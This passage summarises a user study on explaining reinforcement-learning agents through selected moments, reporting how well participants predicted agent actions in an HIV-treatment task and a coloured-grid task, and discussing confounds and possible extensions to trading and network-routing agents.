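The researchers compared two ways of choosing the moments. The 72 participants predicted the agent correctly 45% of the time when the moments were chosen for people who look for similar cases, and 33% of the time when they were chosen for people who work out the agent's goals. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Participants therefore learned something from the graphs, and the choice of moments made a difference, but most participants still couldn't predict the agent reliably. Simulated observers that reasoned the way each summary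 assumed were right 67% to 78% of the time.

In the same study, another 75 people predicted an agent's moves on a coloured grid. They were right 38% of the time with one kind of summary and 37% with the other, compared with 20% for guessing. More than a quarter described working out the agent's goal, for example that it was heading for blue squares, and this group was right 66% of the time. In the HIV task, only one person described reasoning about goals, while 78% looked for similar graphs.

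The grid may have made goals easier to see, but the tasks also differed in other ways. A drug's effects are harder to predict than those of a move on a grid. The researchers had also disguised the names of the disease, the drugs and the measurements, and a doctor who knew those names might have understood the graphs much better.

A chart can also suggest patterns that are irrelevant to the agent's decisions. Some participants compared the overall shapes of the bar graphs. Reordering the six measurements would change the shape without changing the patient's condition, so the graphs of two similar patients might no longer look alike.

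For an agent that trades shares, an analyst could plot prices and holdings before and after each selected moment. For one that routes network traffic, a diagram could show the busiest links, but hundreds of changing links would be hard to follow in a five-second clip. Text could describe the main changes, and reward bars could show how much the agent expected to gain from lower delay or fewer lost messages. None of these studies tested such displays on financial or network data. A useful test would be to have traders or network engineers, who already know what the readings mean, predict the agent's next action or find a known fault.
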